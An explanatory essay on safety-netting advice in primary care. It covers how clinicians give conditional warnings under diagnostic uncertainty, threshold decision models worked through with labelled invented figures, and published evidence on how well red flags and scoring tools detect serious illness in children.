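# Safety-netting in primary care as a model for conditional warnings under diagnostic uncertainty

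## What safety-netting is and what the advice contains

Safety-netting is a way of handling an uncertain diagnosis. Before the patient leaves, the doctor or nurse plans for the possibility that the diagnosis is wrong. Safety-netting advice is the part of the plan that the patient hears, and it covers what to look out for, when, and what to do then. Clinicians give it mostly in emergency departments and in primary care, where people go first with a new complaint. The term dates from 1987 and comes from British general practice, where family doctors are called general practitioners (GPs). Doctors elsewhere use the term less, but *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) points out that they too see the importance of sending patients home with this kind of information. Safety-netting is standard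 practice in Britain, where guidelines recommend it and new GPs are assessed on it. Much less is known about whether it prevents harm.

### One consultation, two versions of the advice

A mother brings her three-year-old son to the GP. He has vomited twice since the previous evening and has loose stools, but he is alert, his mouth is moist and his hands are warm. The GP thinks he has gastroenteritis, a gut infection that usually clears by itself within days. Some more serious illnesses also begin with vomiting, and the GP cannot rule out all of them this early.

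Bad advice to the mother would be "It's probably a bug. Come back if it's not better." Real advice can have about as little detail. Jones, Neill and colleagues (2013) interviewed sixteen doctors and nurses for *The safety netting behaviour of first contact clinicians*, and only one, an out-of-hours nurse, described writing the advice down. The note read "SOS if symptoms worsen, see GP if no better", which the nurse conceded was open to interpretation.

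The mother has to work out for herself what counts as better, how long to wait and whom to ring. If the boy is still vomiting on Tuesday morning, he is not better, but this is entirely ordinary. If the vomiting stops but he lies limp on the sofa and has not passed urine since breakfast, she could count him as better because the symptom she came about has gone, yet he may be in danger.

A good version might go like this:

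> "I think this is gastroenteritis, but it's early and I can't be certain. The vomiting should stop in a day or two, and in most children it has gone within three. The diarrhoea usually lasts five to seven days. Keep offering him drinks. If he gets drowsy or unusually irritable, passes much less urine, or seems to be getting more ill, ring us straight away, or the out-of-hours line if we're closed. If his skin goes pale or blotchy, his hands and feet turn cold, or you can't wake him properly, call an ambulance. Green vomit, blood in his stools or a bad pain in one part of his tummy could mean I've got the diagnosis wrong, and I'd want someone to see him that day. If he's still being sick on Thursday, ring us even if he seems well."

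The durations and most of the signs of dehydration in this invented speech come from *Diarrhoea and vomiting caused by gastroenteritis in under 5s* (2009), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. NICE wants doctors to pass this information on to parents. The green vomit, the blood and the localised pain come from NICE's list for clinicians of signs that suggest another diagnosis, but a parent can check for them too.

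Safety-netting advice can be specific, naming a symptom or event, or generic, saying only "if you are worried" or "any problems". Specific advice is more useful to a parent who doesn't know the signs of dehydration, but it covers only what its author thought of. Official lists tend to mix the two. For a feverish child at home, NICE advises parents to seek further help if the child has a fit, develops a rash that does not fade under pressure, or has a fever for five days or longer. It gives the same advice if the child seems less well, or the parents are more worried, than when they last asked for advice. The five-day limit is also linked to Kawasaki disease, which can damage the arteries of the heart and which NICE asks doctors to consider once a fever has lasted that long.

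### Why the GP cannot simply find out

Sending a child home without a firm diagnosis is normal in general practice. Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that most consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. The clinician is then facing diagnostic uncertainty, meaning they cannot yet tell which illness, if any, explains the symptoms.

People see a GP early in an illness, sometimes within hours, when a dangerous infection can look like a trivial one. Some signs never appear. NICE warns that infants with bacterial meningitis often lack the classic signs, such as a stiff neck. Serious illness is also rare, and Jones and colleagues describe a tiny number of seriously ill children among a vast majority with minor complaints. A GP who sent every feverish child to hospital would miss very few serious illnesses, but would overwhelm the hospital and put many children with minor illnesses through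 tests that cost money and can do harm.

Often, what happens over the next day or two distinguishes a serious case from a harmless one, and the parent, not the doctor, will be there to see it. Jones and colleagues say that safety-netting "serves to extend the consultation", which seems right because the doctor tells the parent enough to interpret what happens afterwards.

### Neighbour's three questions and the Oxford list

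Roger Neighbour introduced the term "safety-netting" in *The Inner Consultation*, his 1987 book on how GPs can conduct a consultation. GPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians, lists the five checkpoints in his model as connecting with the patient, summarising the problem, handing over an agreed plan, safety-netting, and housekeeping, by which Neighbour meant doctors attending to their own condition before the next patient comes in. At the safety-netting checkpoint, the doctor answers three questions. What do I expect to happen if I am right? How will I know if I am wrong? What would I do then?

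Neighbour addressed these questions to the doctor, so a GP could answer all three and make an excellent plan without telling the patient anything. When the GP shares the answers, they make up most of the advice. The doctor's expectations give the patient the time course, which covers how long the illness normally lasts and when its complications usually appear. The signs that would prove the doctor wrong are what clinicians call red flags, observable developments that make a serious outcome more likely. The doctor's plan for that case becomes an instruction about reconsultation, the patient's return to medical care for the same problem.

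In 2009 a group in Oxford, Almond and colleagues, tried to settle what the advice should contain. As Jones and colleagues recount, they used a modified Delphi procedure, in which a panel rates a list of proposals over several rounds and the organisers keep those that most of the panel supports. The panel of GPs, paediatricians and emergency doctors had acutely ill children in mind. It agreed on four things to tell the patient or parent:

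1. that the diagnosis is uncertain, if it is;
2. what exactly to look out for, red flags included, where there is a known risk that the patient will deteriorate;
3. how and where exactly to get further help;
4. what time course to expect, if anyone knows it, with the proviso that a worried parent should not wait for it to run out.

The panel also wanted doctors to record the advice in the patient's notes. It could not agree whether doctors should give patients the advice verbally or in writing.

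Neighbour's questions are based on the possibility that the doctor is wrong. The Oxford panel wanted patients to know about this possibility too, but clinicians have resisted this item more than the others. None of the sixteen clinicians Jones and colleagues interviewed described telling parents about uncertainty. In THIS Institute's *The role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety netting process*, which used invented cases, some participants feared that admitting doubt would cause needless anxiety, leading to unnecessary repeat visits and tests. Others thought it important to mention a serious but unlikely diagnosis, such as cancer, so that patients would come back if their symptoms persisted.

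On logic alone, I would side with the second group, because a parent who has been told that the illness is definitely a virus has little reason to keep watching for something else.

 

Friedemann Smith and colleagues found research suggesting that parents react better when the doctor names the most likely diagnosis and its alternatives than when the doctor says outright that the diagnosis is uncertain.

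The Oxford group regarded the advice as mandatory when the diagnosis is uncertain and could be a serious illness, particularly one that progresses quickly. They also considered it mandatory when the diagnosis is clear but the illness has known complications, and when a patient's age or other illnesses put them at higher risk. "Uncertain diagnosis" is therefore a slightly narrow description of the practice, since a doctor who knows the illness may still not know how it will develop. The vomiting three-year-old needs the advice for both reasons, because the GP may have the diagnosis wrong, or may have it right and the child may still become dehydrated.

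The group also described how safety-netting goes wrong. The clinician may not give the advice, the patient may not hear or understand it, or it may be too vague about what to look for and what to do. Missing or vague advice can be identified from a recording of the consultation, but finding out whether the patient understood it requires asking them. All of this rests on the judgement of clinicians in one city, and their agreement about what to say is not evidence that the advice helps.

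### Follow-up, waiting and reassurance

Planned follow-up is a review, test or referral that takes place whatever happens. If the GP books the boy in for Thursday, he comes even if he has recovered. Safety-netting advice works only if the parent notices a sign and acts on it, and a booked appointment doesn't depend on that. But a Thursday appointment doesn't help a child who becomes dehydrated on Tuesday night.

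Whether doctors prefer to book follow-up or rely on advice seems to depend on where they work. Fernholm, Wannheden and colleagues (2023), in *Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice*, spoke to nine doctors and eight patients or carers in Sweden. The primary care doctors tended to book a visit or a call, which kept the responsibility with them. The emergency doctors could not schedule follow-up, so they stressed the advice, though some admitted that sound, detailed advice was hard to give and that they sometimes just told people to return if they got worse. Nine doctors is a small group, but their reasons are practical and would apply elsewhere.

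The "test of time" is a method of diagnosis in which the doctor waits to see whether symptoms develop or recede, or whether a treatment works. Friedemann Smith and colleagues consider it useful but warn that it risks harm without safety-netting. A patient or parent who doesn't know that the doctor is using this method is unlikely to report what happens.

Plain reassurance ("it's only a virus, he'll be fine") gives only the expected outcome. It is usually right, but when it is wrong, a parent who notices a bad sign has to weigh it against what the doctor said. One paediatric emergency doctor told Jones and colleagues of recent cases in which parents had waited surprisingly long to return, and wondered whether they had been over-reassured. American writers use "temporising" for the false sense of security that follows when a doctor doesn't convey how serious an undiagnosed illness could be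 and that it needs follow-up.

### Where the definitions differ

Writers disagree about how much of this counts as safety-netting, and NICE itself is not consistent. When a doctor has examined a child with gastroenteritis and sent them home, NICE says the safety net must include information on red flags and how to get immediate help, with follow-up if necessary. For a feverish child with some worrying features and no diagnosis, the safety net is "1 or more" of three things: information on warning symptoms, follow-up at a set time and place, or an arrangement with other services for direct access. A doctor could therefore meet the fever standard by booking a follow-up appointment without giving any advice.

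In 2019, reviewers gathered 47 publications on safety-netting, 30 of which defined the term. The reviewers' own definition is broad, covering advice, organised follow-up and the office systems that make sure somebody acts on test results and referrals. They acknowledged that more than half of their material was expert opinion. A recent statement from Imperial College London, *Transforming Clinical Uncertainty into a Strategy for Safe Care*, also includes planned follow-up, where appropriate, in effective safety-netting.

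*Towards an international consensus on safety netting advice for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Heytens and colleagues, 2023) covers only the advice. It reports four rounds of questionnaires put to 41 experts from 13 countries, most of them paediatricians and GPs. The experts arrived at the same content as the Oxford list: the normal course of the provisional diagnosis, the uncertainty, the alarm signs, and where and how to find help. They went further on form, recommending that the clinician give the advice verbally, back it up with written or video material, keep it short and specific to the child, and check that the parents have understood. The paper's concluding summary of what the advice needs to contain omits the uncertainty. This may be only for brevity, but uncertainty is also the item that clinicians are reluctant to voice.

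The wide definition makes sense for anyone running a practice, since a lost test result can harm a patient as badly as a missing warning. The advice is what matters when the question is what to tell a person who will leave and decide alone what to do.

### Conditional warnings and blanket objections

Most of the GP's longer speech consists of conditional warnings, which are sentences of the form "if this happens by then, do that". For example, "If he's still being sick on Thursday, ring us" names an event the mother can check, a time and an action. On Thursday she will know whether the warning applies, and if the vomiting has stopped she can forget about it.

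A blanket objection is a warning or discouragement that applies whatever happens next and gives the person nothing to check. Suppose the GP had said, "I'd be wary of keeping him at home. Children this age can go downhill very quickly." This is true of almost any sick three-year-old. The mother leaves worried, with no way to tell when the worry has become urgent or when she can drop it. If the GP thinks the boy is unsafe at home, the GP should refer him and explain why. A blanket objection is a poor substitute for that, and it is no better when the GP is unsure.

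"Come back if it's not better" falls somewhere between the two. It is phrased as a conditional warning, but it has no date or description of "better", so the mother can check very little.

A conditional warning also depends on the sign it names. Some seriously ill children will never show the sign, and some children with a harmless illness will. A sign's sensitivity is the share of serious cases that show it, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that do not. The advice itself can under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs, or over-triage, which means advising more. A sign can also be hard to recognise even when present. Drowsiness is on most lists, but an out-of-hours doctor told Jones and colleagues that it is difficult to explain to the parents of a baby, because healthy babies sleep for long stretches anyway.

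## When waiting for a sign is better than acting now: the decision theory

An imperfect sign can still be worth waiting for, depending on how likely serious illness was to begin with and how much worse it is to miss a serious illness than to send a healthy child to hospital. In 1975, two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how to weigh these two factors against each other. A small extension of their model shows when "go home and watch for this" is better than both "go to hospital" and "don't worry".

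### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor can learn nothing more today and must decide whether to act. Pauker and Kassirer considered treatment, but *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives a broader definition that also covers referral, which is usually what a GP has to decide.

Let P be the probability that the patient is seriously ill. B is the benefit of acting on a serious case, meaning how much better off a seriously ill patient is if the doctor acts. C is the cost of acting on a harmless case, which includes the journey, the tests and their side effects, the worry, and the appointment that somebody else could have had. A doctor who acts has a chance P of gaining B and a chance 1 − P of losing C, so acting is worthwhile on average when

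P × B > (1 − P) × C

which rearranges to

P > C / (C + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If missing a serious illness is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the doctor doesn't need a unit for measuring harm.

The threshold is low when the illness is dangerous and the action is mild. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable. They want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. For cancer referrals in England, NICE lowered its threshold from 5% to 3% in 2015. Under the formula, that would mean a missed cancer went from being 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to about 32 times as bad, though nobody seems to have calculated it that way.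 *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 3% came from a clinical consensus that balanced earlier diagnosis against an overburdened health service and needless anxiety.

### A thousand invented patients

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand patients consult with the same complaint, and 20 of them (2%) are seriously ill. The threshold for referral is 5%, so a doctor who had to decide today should refer nobody. But over the next two days, a sign will appear in 16 of the 20 ill patients (80%) and 98 of the other 980 (10%).

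Of the 114 patients with the sign, 16 are ill, so the sign raises the probability of illness from 2% to about 14%. Of the 886 without it, 4 are ill, so its absence lowers the probability to about 0.45%. The doctor can refer everyone now, reassure everyone, or tell everyone to come back if the sign appears. In the last column of the table, each unnecessary referral counts as 1 and each serious illness missed or found too late counts as 19, the ratio that gives the 5% threshold.

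| What the doctor does | Patients referred or returning | Serious illnesses found in time | Missed or found too late | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Reassures everyone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 380 |
| Gives conditional advice, and all with the sign return | 114 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 174 |
| Gives the same advice, and half of them return | 57 | 8 | 12 | 49 | 277 |
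| Gives the same advice, but the sign comes too late to help | 114 | 0 | 20 | 98 | 478 |

Conditional advice has by far the lowest loss. It finds 16 of the 20 serious illnesses with about a ninth of the referrals. The four patients it misses never develop the sign, so the GP has good reason to add a generic line such as "or if you're worried" to a specific warning.

When only half of those with the sign return, the advice does half as much good, but it also causes half as many unnecessary visits. It is still better than reassurance, because those who return are as likely to be ill as before. This assumes that ill and well patients are equally likely to return. If ill patients return less often, for example because some live alone and are too unwell to phone, the advice would do worse than the table suggests.

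If the sign appears too late, all 16 ill patients come back when the doctor can no longer help them, and 98 healthy people come back unnecessarily. On these numbers, the advice is worse than plain reassurance. A sign that appears while some of the benefit is still available can be good enough, and here the break-even point is about a third of B.

### Between reassurance and referral

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered the case in which the doctor can still learn more, and replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. A conditional warning works like a test that the patient carries out at home, so the same mathematics applies.

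Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the two limits by asking where the expected cost of testing equals the cost of doing nothing, and where it equals the cost of treating everyone. Write s for the sign's sensitivity, f for the share of harmless cases that show it, and T for the cost of the test itself. Then

lower limit = (f × C + T) / (s × B + f × C)

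upper limit = ((1 − f) × C − T) / ((1 − s) × B + (1 − f) × C).

With the invented figures and T set to zero, waiting for the sign is best for any patient whose probability of serious illness is between about 0.65% and 19%. At the lower limit, the presence of the sign raises the probability just to the 5% threshold, and at the upper limit, its absence lowers the probability just to that threshold.

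The upper limit means that waiting can be right even for a patient above the treatment threshold. For 1,000 patients who each have a 10% chance of serious illness, referring them all gives a total loss of 900 on the table's scale, while waiting for the sign gives 470. The 5% rule doesn't apply here because it assumes the doctor will learn nothing more, and waiting two days will provide more information.

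However, this result depends on how many patients return and how much benefit is lost by waiting. If only half of the patients with the sign return, the upper limit for waiting drops from 19% to about 8%, and the doctor should refer patients with a 10% chance of disease at once. The doctor should also refer them at once if the delay removes more than about 28% of the benefit, even if everyone returns. For example, a GP who thought a child had a 10% chance of bacterial meningitis would not send the child home to wait for a rash.

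T is easy to forget because a warning needs no equipment, but the warning burdens the family, who may spend the night checking on a child who is fine. In the original example, reassurance is better than conditional advice once the burden of watching on each family exceeds about a fifth of the burden of an unnecessary referral.

Driffield and Smith (2007) used methods for pricing financial options to reach a similar three-way division in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*. A patient who waits keeps the option of having treatment later, much as an investor can hold the right to buy a share without buying it yet. Their example was abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that doctors can monitor. The doctor discharges the patient if the expected benefit of treatment is very low, treats at once if it is high, and continues monitoring if it is in between.

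Their patients have regular tests, but a patient at home has only the advice. In the malpractice claims analysed in *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions*, GPs defended waiting as a diagnostic tool, provided that they arranged follow-up and the patient knew the alarm signs. Some of the patients had never heard when to come back, so they bore the risk of waiting without the information that would have justified it.

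### Five conditions for a useful conditional warning

Two more quantities complete the model. Let r be the share of people with the sign who act on the advice, and k the share of B that is still available when they do. Compared with reassurance, the advice then gains, per patient,

r × (P × s × k × B − (1 − P) × f × C)

minus T. A conditional warning is useful only if it meets five conditions, and each of them concerns a term in this expression.

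1. The sign comes before irreversible harm. Otherwise k is close to zero, as in the last row of the table.
2. The person can observe it. A crackle that only a stethoscope picks up has an s of zero at home. If parents report drowsiness about as often in well babies as in ill ones, s is no higher than f.
3. It moves the probability across the threshold. Suppose a weaker sign appears in half of the ill and a fifth of the well. It would bring back 206 of the 1,000 patients, 10 of them ill. That is a probability of 4.9%, so even patients with the sign would be just below the threshold, and the doctor would have no reason to refer them. For a patient who starts above the threshold, the absence of the sign has to bring the probability below it.
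4. A useful action is still open. B is zero if no treatment exists, or if the sign appears on a Saturday night and the only place to go opens on Monday.
5. The person will take that action. If nobody does, r is zero and the advice achieves no more than reassurance would have.

The third condition is an old rule about medical tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. If the doctor would otherwise have reassured the patient, failing the fifth condition only wastes the advice. A late or weak sign is worse, because it brings healthy people back unnecessarily. None of the conditions is specific to medicine, so they could apply equally to a warning from an AI assistant.

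### Why a blanket objection cannot sort the ill from the well

The warning "Children this age can go downhill very quickly" applies equally to the ill and well patients in the example. Suppose it frightens 114 of them into coming back, the same number as returned with the sign. About 2 of the 114 are ill, so the probability of serious illness among those who return is still 2%. The total loss is about 448, compared with 380 for reassurance and 174 for the conditional warning.

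Making the warning more frightening does not help, because the best plan is never to scare a random share of patients into returning. When the probability is below 5%, each extra patient who returns at random adds more cost than benefit, and the total cost rises steadily from 380 when nobody returns to 980 when everyone does. Above 5%, each extra return is worth having, so the doctor should refer everyone.

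A blanket objection can still inform people. A parent who thought there was no risk learns that there is some, and might cancel a camping trip far from any hospital. Frightened parents also don't return at random, since those whose children look worst are probably the most likely to come. In that case, parents' own observations determine who returns, and the doctor could have improved those observations by saying what to look for.

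### If the probabilities are guesses

No GP knows that a child's risk is 2%, and doctors who put numbers on such risks tend to be badly wrong. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports how 553 primary care practitioners in the United States responded to clinical scenarios. For a woman with symptoms of pneumonia, their median estimate before any test was 80%, while the evidence supported 25–42%. For breast cancer in a woman with no symptoms, it was 5%, while the evidence supported 0.2–0.3%. The practitioners were also asked how likely a person is to have a disease that affects one in 1,000 people, after a positive result on a test that catches every case but is falsely positive in 5% of healthy people. Their median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis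 probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports the same median answer to this question from 414 doctors in Istanbul.

The threshold is no firmer, because it moves with doctors' experiences. Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023) found this in interviews with nine German primary care doctors, reported in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*. One doctor had seen a nurse with back pain who turned out to be having a heart attack and died, and he now sent patients to hospital on the slightest suspicion. Another had lost an 82-year-old patient after heart surgery and preferred to wait and see.

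The risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile also depends on the patient's values. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) worked through the decision to keep taking a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Continuing the drug becomes worthwhile at a 5.9% risk of another clot for patients who regard a clot and a bleed as equally bad, but at a 0.3% risk for those who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot.

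The inputs are guesses, but a conclusion can still be right when the guesses are wrong if it holds over a wide enough range of values. The next table varies one input of the invented example at a time and shows how far it can move before referring everyone or reassuring everyone becomes the better choice. It leaves out the burden of watching.

| Input | Value in the example | Conditional advice remains best |
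|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious illness | 2% | from 0.65% to 19% |
| Treatment threshold | 5% | from 0.45% to 14% |
| Share of the ill who show the sign | 80% | above 26% |
| Share of the well who show the sign | 10% | below 31% |
| Share of the benefit left when the sign appears | 100% | above 32% |
| Share of those with the sign who return | 100% | at any share above zero |

The doctor should still give the conditional advice if they consider a missed illness anywhere from 7 to 200 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Morgan and colleagues summarise their practitioners' overestimates of probability as two- to tenfold. Errors of that size would turn 2% into 4% to 20%, and the doctor would wrongly refer everyone only at the very top of that range.

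The margins shrink when several inputs are wrong at once. If the true probability is 1% and the sign appears in 20% of well patients, reassurance is the better choice, although neither change alone would make it so. The case against the blanket objection is more robust because it holds for any probability and threshold.

Guesses matter more when a health service has to decide whom to investigate straight away. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* estimates how many adults aged 40 and over in England consulted in 2016 with features of one of the 11 most common cancers. At a 3% threshold, 5,682 per 100,000 would have qualified for urgent investigation, compared with 6,156 at 2% and 12,932 at 1%. A consensus panel that lowered the threshold from 3% to 2% would hardly change the workload, but lowering it again to 1% would roughly double it.

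They also matter when the choice between waiting and acting is close. Quinlan, O’Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, compared immediate referral for a breast symptom with six to eight weeks of watchful waiting under a GP. They asked 35 women without symptoms what risk of death they would accept to avoid each of 11 outcomes, then combined the answers with probabilities taken mostly from published studies. Waiting came out better for 25 women. But the researchers found no published figure for the chance of cancer in a woman who returns after waiting, so they used a clinical estimate of 10%. When they set that chance at 5%, waiting came out better for 31 women, and at 18% for only 10.

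The 10% looks too low. In the model, 6% of the women who go straight to the clinic have cancer. Of those who wait, 34% return and 10% of these have cancer, which is 3.4% of all the women who wait. Waiting does not make breast cancer go away, so the model appears to leave out women who have cancer and don't come back. If 18% of the returning women had cancer, the two groups would have about the same proportion of cancers, and at that figure referral was better for most of the women. Leaving out the women with cancer who don't return makes waiting look better than it is, just as conditional advice would look better in the invented example without the four patients it misses.

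## How well warning signs separate serious from harmless illness

The sign in the invented example appeared in 80% of the seriously ill patients and 10% of the others, but few real signs are nearly that common in serious illness. Most red flags are rare in children with minor illnesses, so they are alarming when they appear. But they are also rare in seriously ill children, so a parent who sees none of them has only weak evidence that the illness is minor.

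### Red flags in sick children

*Diagnostic value of clinical features at presentation to identify serious infection*, a 2010 review by Van den Bruel and colleagues, gathered 30 studies of children seen outside hospital wards in developed countries. The reviewers scored each sign by two likelihood ratios. The positive ratio is how many times more common the sign is in seriously ill children than in the others, and the negative ratio is the same comparison for the sign's absence. Multiplying the odds of serious illness by the matching ratio gives the odds once a clinician knows whether the sign is present. The reviewers treated a sign as a red flag if its positive ratio was above 5, and as able to rule out serious infection if its negative ratio was below 0.2. Many signs were red flags, but the reviewers concluded that no single sign could rule out serious infection.

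*Systematic review and validation of prediction rules for identifying children* (Thompson, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2012) is the fuller version of this work. Only one of its 35 studies included general practice. That study covered 3,981 Belgian children who had been ill for five days at most, and about 31 of them (0.78%) had a serious infection such as pneumonia or meningitis. The table converts that study's likelihood ratios into percentages. The first column of figures is the sensitivity, and the specificity is 100% minus the figure in the second column.

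| Sign at the consultation | Seriously ill children with it | Other children with it | Risk if present | Risk if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's gut feeling that something is wrong | 63% | 3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Parent thinks this illness differs from earlier ones | 47% | 3% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Drowsiness | 39% | 6% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Rapid breathing | 32% | 3% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Cyanosis (bluish skin or lips) | 7% | 0.1% | 29% | 0.7% |
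| Petechial rash (tiny spots of bleeding) | 3% | 0.3% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Temperature of 38 °C or more | 83% | 55% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

A petechial rash raises the risk of serious illness from 0.8% to 9%, so a parent who sees one should get help at once. But only about one of the 31 seriously ill children had the rash, so parents who waited for it would have missed almost all the serious illnesses. The figures for the rarest signs are also very imprecise. The true likelihood ratio for the rash could be anywhere between 1.65 and 95.

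The best sign a parent could report was their own impression that this illness was unlike earlier ones. This supports the generic line at the end of the advice and suggests a better wording. "If this seems different from his other illnesses" is more useful than "if you're worried" because it gives the mother something to compare the illness with. This wording will help less with a first baby who has never been ill.

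The doctor's gut feeling did better still, but it partly reflects the parent's concern. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* describes a second analysis of the Belgian data, in which parental concern was the factor most strongly associated with the doctor's gut feeling. That analysis counted only bacterial infections that needed more than 24 hours in hospital, which left 21 cases. Both results come from one group of children, very few of whom were seriously ill.

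A combination of signs can be reassuring even when no single sign is. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that pneumonia was very unlikely if the child was not short of breath and the parent was not concerned (negative likelihood ratio 0.07). The best rule in the Belgian study had a ratio of 0.04, but when Thompson and colleagues tested it on other groups where serious infection was fairly uncommon, the ratio rose to between 0.11 and 0.28, which is less reassuring. A parent could not use this rule at home because its first question is whether the doctor senses that something is wrong.

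Red flags also vary from place to place. *The Predictive Value of the NICE “Red Traffic Lights”* examined the features that NICE treats as high-risk in feverish children, using data from several European settings. Only four had a likelihood ratio above 5 in more than one setting:

- the child does not wake, or does not stay awake when roused
- a rash that does not fade under pressure
- skin that is slow to spring back when pinched
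- signs of a problem in one part of the nervous system, such as weakness in one limb.

A parent can check the first two without training.

### Common in the ill, and common in everyone else

Fever has the highest sensitivity in the table but is the worst trigger for a return visit. It was present in 83% of the seriously ill children and 55% of the others. Because the others outnumber the seriously ill by more than a hundred to one, a child with a fever has only a 1.2% risk of serious illness. Advice to return for any temperature over 38 °C would bring back more than half of the children who were not seriously ill.

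A higher temperature cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more seriously ill children. With a cut-off of 39 °C, fever was present in about a quarter of the children without serious illness, but in only 55% of those with it. A fever of at least 40 °C raised the risk of serious illness to 5%, about the same as drowsiness did.

Researchers compared parents' reports of 345 children with meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis and blood poisoning, with reports of 407 children whom GPs had seen with minor feverish illnesses. About two in five children with the disease had cold hands and feet, and a similar proportion had leg pain. Among the children with minor illnesses, 18% had cold hands and feet and under 6% had leg pain, giving likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 7.6 respectively. Parents reported pale skin in 41% of the minor illnesses, more often than in meningococcal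 disease.

The same arithmetic applies to adults with possible cancer. At NICE's 3% threshold for urgent referral, 97 of every 100 people with the symptom do not have cancer. A symptom can fall below that threshold even if most people with the cancer have it. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people who consult have a certain cancer, and a symptom affects 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. A person with the symptom then has a 0.8% chance of having the cancer. The GP has little reason to refer on that symptom alone, and has to rely on how it changes over the following weeks.

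### Traffic lights and early-warning scores

If single signs are weak, a tool that combines them might do better. NICE's traffic-light system sorts sick children under five by their worst feature. GPs should refer "red" children urgently, can either refer "amber" children or send them home with safety-netting advice, and can manage "green" children at home.

In *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children presenting to general practice*, Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues (2022) tested the system on 6,703 children in England and Wales. Doctors had recorded the children's clinical features between 2010 and 2012 for a study of urine infections. The researchers linked these records to hospital data and looked for unplanned admissions with a serious illness within seven days. Only 17 children had such an admission, eight of them with pneumonia.

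A later paper, *Assessing children who are acutely ill in general practice* (Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues, 2024), tested two hospital scores on the same children. The National Paediatric Early Warning System (PEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs and similar findings. The Liverpool score, LqSOFA, has four items: heart rate, breathing rate, consciousness, and how quickly colour returns to skin after pressure. The outcome this time was any admission within two days, and 1.6% of the children were admitted.

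| Tool and cut-off | Children flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged children with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, red | 32% | 58.8% | 68.5% | 0.5% |
| NICE, red or amber | 94% | 100% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| PEWS, 1 point or more | 68% | 81.0% | 32.5% | 1.9% |
| PEWS, 3 points or more | 14% | 39.2% | 86.4% | 4.5% |
| LqSOFA, 1 point or more | 16% | 30.6% | 84.7% | 3.0% |
| LqSOFA, 2 points or more | 0.6% | 7.1% | 99.5% | 19.4% |

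Red or amber ratings caught 100% of the serious cases, but this means little because the tool flagged 94% of all the children. A GP who picked 94% of them at random would have had a 37% chance of catching all 17 serious cases. One feature, not responding normally to people, accounted for 97% of the amber ratings and 61% of the red ones, but a feverish toddler may well not smile at a stranger in a surgery even when the illness is not serious.

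Similarly, 99.1% of the children with a PEWS of zero stayed out of hospital for the next two days, but so did 98.4% of all the children in that analysis. A GP who ignored the score and predicted no admissions would have been right almost as often. Clark and colleagues attribute the 99.1% figure to the rarity of admission and advise against using either score in its current form in general practice.

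GPs had not been following the traffic light system. *Aspects of triage for infants* cites a study in which GPs made same-day referrals for only 1.6% of children with a red feature. Following the system would have meant sending a third of all the children in the study to hospital.

The study's limitations are reasons not to reject the tools completely. With only 17 serious cases, the sensitivity of the red category could be anywhere from 33% to 82%. The researchers could not match about a third of NICE's features to their data, and the missing ones were mostly red, including neck stiffness. Hospital admission is also a rough measure of illness, since doctors admit some children for social reasons. But the low specificity doesn't depend on the 17 cases, and adding the missing features would have flagged even more children.

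Half of the seriously ill children entered hospital two or more days after seeing the GP, and this delay may be the most useful figure for advice to be used at home. Seven of the 17 seriously ill children were in the amber group of about 4,200, where the GP may send the child home with advice. That is one serious illness in 600 children, and no tool in the table could have identified it on the day of the visit.

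LqSOFA performed much better in the emergency department, the setting it was designed for. There, a score of one or more identified 72% of the feverish children who later needed critical care, with about the same specificity as in general practice. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is loose. Clark and colleagues think that children are at a later stage of illness when they reach hospital, and signs that work then may not have appeared when the child sees a GP. A list of warning signs copied from hospital practice could have the same weakness.

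### Meningococcal disease by the hour

Parents of 448 children with meningococcal disease, 103 of whom died, described how the illness had developed. In the first four to six hours, most children had only symptoms that a viral illness could also cause. The classic signs (a bleeding rash, signs of meningitis and impaired consciousness) appeared late, with median onset times between 13 and 22 hours. The median time to reach hospital was 19 hours, and children could be close to death by 24 hours.

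Leg pain, cold hands and feet, or an abnormal skin colour appeared sooner, at a median of eight hours, in 72% of the children. A parent who acted on these signs could have gained about 11 hours.

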